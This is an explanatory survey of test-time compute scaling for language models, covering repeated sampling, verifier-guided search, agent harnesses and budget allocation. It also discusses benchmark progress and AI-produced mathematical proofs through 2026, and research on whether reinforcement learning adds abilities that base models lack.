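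Models do seem to produce sound solutions that a better verifier could pick out. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and judged more than 90% of them sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. Automatic tests for computer programs can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of the 122 problems they checked in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, had tests that rejected solutions the dataset lists as correct.

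Coverage usually grew smoothly with the number of attempts, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. On CodeContests, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But no model in the older Pythia family solved any of those problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia was trained on less code.

### Search guided by a verifier

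If a solution goes wrong in its second line, a system that scores only complete attempts still generates the rest. Search can abandon the solution earlier because it uses a process reward model, which scores each step rather than only the final answer. Snell and colleagues trained theirs without human labels, by having the language model continue from each step many times and recording how often it reached the right answer.

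They then used the scores for beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the language model writes 16 possible first steps. The system keeps the four with the highest scores, and the model writes four continuations of each, making 16 partial solutions again. The process repeats until the solutions are complete. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before the system scores it, so every choice takes more computation.

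With small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-n. As the budget rose towards 256 attempts, its advantage shrank and it often did worse, probably because a more thorough search also finds more solutions that the reward model overrates. Some of these overrated solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long. Cobbe and colleagues had found the same problem with their verifier in 2021. Lookahead search generally did worst of the three with the same amount of computation.

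The results also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by the model's own success rate. On easy questions, larger budgets made beam search less accurate. On moderately hard ones it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty used a quarter of the computation (16 attempts instead of 64) and nearly matched best-of-n's accuracy. However, they had the model attempt every question 2,048 times to determine its difficulty and didn't count that computation, so a user could not expect to save as much.

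Later work on other models supports the general point. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. The best strategy for using extra computation depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the amount of computation available.

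### Repeated calls in a harness

Fixing a fault in a large program takes information that the question does not contain. A harness gives the model a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, such as to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Some harnesses also run the program's tests and return any errors. When the text becomes too long for the model to process, the harness can save notes on the findings so far and start the next call from those notes.

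Saved notes work like a chain of thought, since each call continues from an intermediate result. Tools also give the model new information about whether a step worked, which longer reasoning cannot provide. But a false statement in the notes can cause errors in every later call. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success and the system never corrects a mistake, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on how often the tools reveal an error while the model can still fix it.

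A model can also make repeated attempts using a harness. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tools for finding and editing code, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults from public software projects. Each attempt was an entire exchange between the model and the harness. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults when it had one attempt at each. When it had 250, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the faults. The best system limited to a single attempt had fixed 43%.

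The 56% measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug might have no test that can identify the correct fix. The benchmark's tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, where they could give different results for the same code.

### Dividing attempts among questions

Giving every question the same number of attempts wastes computation. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models on seven benchmarks with three ways of selecting an answer, or 84 combinations. For each combination, they found the number of attempts per question that gave the highest overall accuracy, then the smallest number that gave the best result on each question. In 79 combinations, questions needed fewer attempts on average than the shared number, and in 78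 they needed less than half as many.

The shared budget was higher because accuracy on a minority of questions kept improving as the number of attempts grew. The model always got others right or always got them wrong, so one attempt was as good as a hundred. On some, accuracy fell towards zero with more attempts, as happens with voting when the most common answer is wrong.

If a verifier is available, there is a simple rule for dividing the attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the derivation. A question with success rate p remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so one more attempt adds

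p(1 − p)^k

to the expected number of questions solved. The rule gives each new attempt to the question for which this value is highest.

With a budget of 12 attempts for three questions whose success rates are 90%, 30% and 1%, the rule gives two attempts to the first question, ten to the second and none to the third. The model then solves 1.96 questions on average, compared with 1.80 if each question gets four attempts. After k attempts, another attempt is most valuable when the success rate p is 1/(k + 1), which is 20% after four attempts. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, also reports that one more attempt is most valuable at intermediate difficulty for language models.

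In practice the success rates are unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proposes estimating them from a few attempts at every question, then dividing up the rest of the budget. But so few attempts can give a misleading estimate. If a model has a 30% success rate on a question, its first four attempts will all fail about 24% of the time, making the question seem unsolvable.

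Wang and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the best number of attempts from the model's internal state after it has read the question. With Qwen3-4B and majority voting on the 2025 AIME, this cut peak memory use by 83% and total time by 44%, while accuracy stayed at about 54.5%. Methods that stopped every few attempts to decide whether to continue often took longer than making every attempt at once, because graphics processors can run many attempts in parallel. In one setup, 128 parallel attempts took only two to three times as long as one.

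Allocating attempts well cannot make up for selecting answers poorly. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that extra attempts can lower accuracy by adding plausible wrong answers. In the earlier example, 30% of attempts at a question succeeded and 40% gave the same wrong answer. The rule would give that question many attempts, and majority voting would then probably return the wrong answer.

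### Smaller models with more attempts

A small model can make several attempts for the price of one from a large model. Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Training the larger model takes about 14 times the computation, so choosing the smaller one frees computation for answering. How much it frees per answer depends on R, the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number in its pretraining data. For equal total computation, the smaller model can use

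14 + 39/R

times its normal computation on each answer. At R = 0.16, this is about 258 times, but at R = 22 it is only about 16, because heavy use leaves less of the saving for each answer. With light use, the smaller model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions. The larger one tended to win on hard questions, especially with heavy use, which is what the developer of a popular product should expect.

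Brown and colleagues also found that the best model size depended on the task. Given the same amount of computation to answer, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had better coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K and MATH, but the larger version was almost always better on CodeContests.

These comparisons use models that have already been trained. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how developers should train a model they know will make many attempts. A common rule, from work on a model called Chinchilla, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule is meant to give the best predictions for a fixed amount of training computation, and it leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Roberts and colleagues chose the model's size, the amount of training data and the number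 of attempts together, using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

Their results favoured much smaller models trained for much longer. In one comparison with fixed compute budgets for training and answering, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts with roughly the computation that a model with 901 million parameters used for one. On a set of simple arithmetic reasoning questions, the smaller model reached a pass@k of 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the larger one. After fine-tuning, the results still favoured small models, but less strongly.

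Pass@k assumes perfect selection, so the small models would lose some of this advantage when a system has to choose among its own answers. The tasks were also simple, and the forecasts for large training runs extrapolate from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues tested fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off holds for models trained to write long chains of thought.

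## What reasoning models have achieved on hard tests

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published its own tests comparing the model with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Frontier models have since come close to perfect scores on much harder tests and have helped settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

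### Benchmark scores since 2024

The table gives an early result and a more recent one for each of five measures. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI tests. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates time horizons.

| Measure | Early result | More recent result |
|---|---|---|
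| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% for reasoning models, March 2025 | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes, GPT-4, released March 2023 | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8, GPT-4, March 2023 | 167, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

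In ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the model must apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the model must work out the controls and goal by playing. People can solve all of them. In July 2026, between the two results in the table, the foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The early score comes from the original 50 problems and the later one from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026. Some of the improvement may come from repairing problems that no model could have got right, but that could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had since solved the last problem that no AI had solved,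 and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the faster pace. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the newest models reliably.

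The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The change came roughly five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning training could still account for much of it, because a change of slope is hard to date precisely from a few record-setting models, but the timing is weak evidence that it does.

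### From Olympiad problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write proofs that can run to several pages, according to Scientific American. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

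OpenAI said it had optimised its model very little for the Olympiad, and the model used no external tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Google, by contrast, gave its model extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's model also reasoned for hours, whereas o1 had reasoned for seconds, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

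Open problems are harder to use as a test because nobody has the answer, and it is sometimes unclear whether a problem is still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

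OpenAI made stronger claims in 2026. It announced a disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May, and later presented results on ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of Astra produced the ten results for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

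In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model worked for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million on computation. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. If they were true, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model could find unaided.

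### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

On average, each result used roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure. The zeta result was one of the exceptions, and people edited that manuscript for readability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds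 of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI did disclose how many problems the model had attempted, which it had not done in August.

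Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the manuscript and whether the result is new.

The other proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar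 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he asks OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. These would help outsiders see which kinds of problem the method suits, which the successes alone can't show.

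### Later claims in computer science, physics and mathematics

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The evidence for the three results differs greatly.

The result in computer science concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. The formula contains n variables that can each be true or false, in clauses of up to three, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds that any algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some constant c greater than zero. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

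2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no positive c works and the hypothesis is false. But the saving grows extremely slowly with n. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

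OpenAI said that its model found a proof on 16 October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and that it had a Lean version the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, agreed to lead a review with Ryan Williams of MIT but wrote that their involvement should not count as certification.

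Stronger confirmation came from new proofs of the result. Anthropic released its own, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days. Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof but already thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof. They had used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem but said the main ideas were their own, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

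The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can stay focused over time. The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI published the manuscript and completed a Lean version the day after the model produced the proof. All three results were awaiting independent verification on 27 October, according to the journalist 张 (2026) in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*.

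OpenAI says its model proved the existence of certain quantum field theories in four dimensions, including the theory of the strong nuclear force, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the company has not published the proof. OpenAI gave the material to a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement does not make clear what the model has proved. The independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on such releases called on the company to publish the details at once.

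The most thoroughly checked of the major results came from Anthropic. On 20 November Alpöge, by then on its staff, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It filled 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the formal statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checking programs. A physics student published an objection, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reports that experts still consider the proof sound. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, so OpenAI's weaker claim about 7/8 is now known to be true, whether or not OpenAI's proof is sound.

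The Riemann proof was also a collaboration. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he chose the approach by combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then suggested a crucial quantity in the argument and got well ahead of him near the end. Unlike a benchmark score for a model working alone, the proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

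### What can be credited to reasoning training

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because OpenAI did not disclose everything it had changed between them. DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero isolates it better, because the base model stayed the same. Reinforcement learning added 62 points on the AIME, and voting across repeated attempts added only 9 more. But R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, so the 62 points include the effect of more computation per answer.

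Running one trained model with different amounts of computation isolates the effect of that computation. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. It scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times the computation. The extra computation added about 12 points, or an average of 1.6 for each doubling. OpenAI had also trained this version on public ARC puzzles, so even the lower score reflects some preparation for the test.

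GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 isolate the harness instead. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for the same model:

- 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models.
- 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it has available at each call.

The model was the same in both cases, so neither a larger base model nor more reinforcement learning can explain the 37-point difference. Better context management could plausibly matter that much, because in a long game the model has to keep track of what it has already learned about the rules. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, but the 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra can do with good software around it.

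The 100 points can't be divided into 37 from the harness and 63 from reasoning training, because the first score also depends on the base model, its data and the computation it used. A weak model might gain almost nothing from the better harness because it never works out a rule worth remembering, so the gain from training may depend on the harness. If a model scored 1% with either harness before reinforcement learning, training would add about 62 points with the first harness and 99 with the second.

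An experimenter could settle the matter with four runs, testing the model before and after reinforcement learning with each harness. Outsiders can't do this for frontier models because developers seldom release the earlier version. The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate from published results how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning.

The same difficulty affects the research results. OpenAI attributed its Olympiad score to general advances in reinforcement learning and computation, but has not published a comparison that would test this. The fixed procedure used for the October manuscripts rules out heavy human guidance on most problems, but it does not show how many the model would have solved with less reinforcement learning, or with ten minutes of computation instead of three hours.

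### Limits of the tests

Some benchmark problems have errors in them or in the tests used to grade them. In June 2026 Epoch updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that developers had long used to compare coding models. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

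The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. The two faults can reinforce each other, since a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that rejects equally good alternatives. Keeping a test private reduces this risk. Open problems have no answer key to leak, so a new proof is better evidence in this respect, but a model can still find an answer that someone has already published, as happened with the Erdős problems.

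Test designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, and ARC-AGI-3 automatically detects whether a player has won. The Decoder's article on the Olympiad model reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that reinforcement learning can improve models most efficiently on such tasks. The models' record is therefore strongest where the training method should work best, and it is a poor guide to performance in most paid work.

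Even in mathematics, a proof can pass an automatic check and still be of little use to a reader. One mathematician found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI's model had solved and tried to read the manuscript. He told a colleague, who described the episode in Information Age, that as a journal editor he would have thrown the manuscript away.

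## Whether training adds abilities the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME by 62 points, but researchers disagree about whether such gains reflect new abilities. Some think the base model could already solve the extra problems occasionally, and training made it solve them reliably. If so, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and raising that limit takes better pretraining or a stronger teacher. Others think training taught the model solutions that the base model could not have produced, which would mean a model could keep extending its abilities through further reinforcement learning.

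GRPO reinforces only attempts that the model has made, which partly supports the first view. But what a model learns on one problem changes how it approaches others, so training could still lead it to solutions it would not have found before.

### Comparing models over many attempts

Most tests of the two views use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers give the base and trained models the same number of attempts at each problem, then increase that number. If the base model catches up, the trained model's advantage was reliability.

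Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A on 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

| Model | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 51% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

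Training nearly triples pass@1, and all of the gain comes from A. With 256 attempts, however, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model's score stays at 50% however many attempts it makes, and the base model overtakes it at the eighth attempt.

The average can also hide a gain. If training had taken a third problem from 0% to 50%, pass@256 would be about 64% before training and 67% after. The scores would be almost equal, even though the model had learned to solve one problem and lost the ability to solve another. A careful comparison therefore requires checking which problems each model solves, as well as how many.

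### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with a version other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME, and gave each model 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

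The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and moved ahead on every benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

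Yue and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested the trained model on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and reduced coverage, measured by pass@256, by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Meanwhile, pass@1 on the training problems kept rising, from 26.1% to 42.5%. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from continuing to train on the same small set of problems, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

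The base model could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had also solved 19 of those.

The trained model's coverage may be lower than the base model's because its attempts are too alike. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised its temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's, so loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing.

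They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions were typical of what the base model was likely to write. This is their most direct evidence that training had not introduced new lines of reasoning, but it covers only 16 solutions to each of two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that models trained with the kind of reinforcement learning they tested are limited to the abilities of their base model. They found no such limit for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. A model of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does, although the reinforcement learning they tested had not taught it to.

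### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base model's success when it is given many attempts could therefore come from guesses or from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the correct answers to the hardest problems by hand. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. For the AIME, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model produced a sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six.

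Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, systematically checked chains of thought. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is calculated like pass@k, except that an attempt counts as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 to judge each chain of thought several times.

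One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those in the training set.

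The result depends on the accuracy of the model used as judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, but a model of this size can still misjudge difficult mathematics. CoT-pass@k also rejects incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skips steps may get no credit for a valid solution. The measure weakens the claim that base models catch up on hard mathematics, but it does not weaken the programming evidence, because guessing can hardly explain solutions that pass a set of tests.

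Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

and the standard deviation is about 0.44. GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, even though the checker looks only at the answer. The argument holds whenever sound reasoning is more likely to succeed than flawed reasoning. But it starts from sound attempts that the model already makes, so it is also what someone who holds the first view would expect.

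### Longer training on more subjects

Most early experiments trained on one subject for a few hundred steps. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) suggested that this was too narrow and too short for a model to explore. It trains a model for much longer on varied tasks. To keep the model exploring, it uses DAPO's wider clipping range and dynamic sampling, and periodically updates the reference copy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

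In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models with the model they were trained from. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The starting model had already learned to imitate R1's solutions, so it was a distilled model rather than a true base model. The test used 3,404 questions from mathematics, science, programming, factual recall and logic puzzles. The models made thousands of attempts at most of the questions, and up to 16,384 at some puzzles.

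For the second ProRL model, the results were:

- both models solved 2,388 questions;
- neither solved 793;
- only the starting model solved 175;
- only the trained model solved 48, of which 9 were in mathematics.

Training therefore let the model solve some new questions, mostly outside mathematics, but for each one it gained, it lost the ability to solve more than three others. The larger models that Wu and colleagues tested also lost more questions than they gained, by smaller margins. Two models with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each.

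Some of these changes are probably chance. Suppose both models solve a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, and each makes 2,048 attempts. About 23% of the time only the trained model will succeed, and equally often only the starting model will. Chance affects both counts equally, so it can't explain why losses outnumber gains, but it makes the 48 gains weaker evidence of new abilities. Better evidence comes from three kinds of puzzle on which the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

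The puzzles also show that training can greatly improve a model's accuracy in one attempt without increasing the number of questions it can solve over many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

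Wu and colleagues then compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and mathematics problems. Fine-tuning maintained or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). This fits the earlier finding on distillation, since fine-tuning gives the model worked solutions to imitate.

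### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can also add the ability to combine skills a model already has. Without this ability, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately may still fail at f(g(x)).

Moderate improvements on single steps can turn a problem that seems impossible into one the model solves regularly. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem on 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of its attempts. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem on 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its attempts.

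Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, tested this with four disguised algebraic systems, to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the answers. One system describes movements along a line, using letters as base-7 digits. "Forward ad" means 3 steps forward and "back ef" means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or "back ec". The training set had 12,800 problems with one operation each, and the test set had 800 problems with two to five operations each.

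They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 12 billion parameters or fewer for 100 steps of GRPO. After training, the models solved 22.6% of the test problems they had previously failed on all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Their average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. A model's accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, as the argument predicts. Some Llama and Gemma models became worse at single operations they had previously mastered, so here too models lost some abilities while gaining others.

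Whether the original models could already solve these problems depends on how many attempts they are given. A model with a success rate of 0.24% fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues would often class such a problem as newly solvable, while Yue and colleagues, with 1,024 attempts, would usually find that the original model could already solve it.

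Training on single steps also has limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of algebra problems in which each part uses the previous part's result. Reinforcement learning made models much better at chains of three to five parts if they had seen two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning. The same reinforcement learning did not improve models that had learned the individual skills without seeing any chains.

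*Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The disagreement may depend on whether the model ever chains the skills successfully before reinforcement learning starts, since GRPO needs some successes to reinforce. Wang and colleagues used models that had already been through general training, so these models could probably carry a result from one step to the next.

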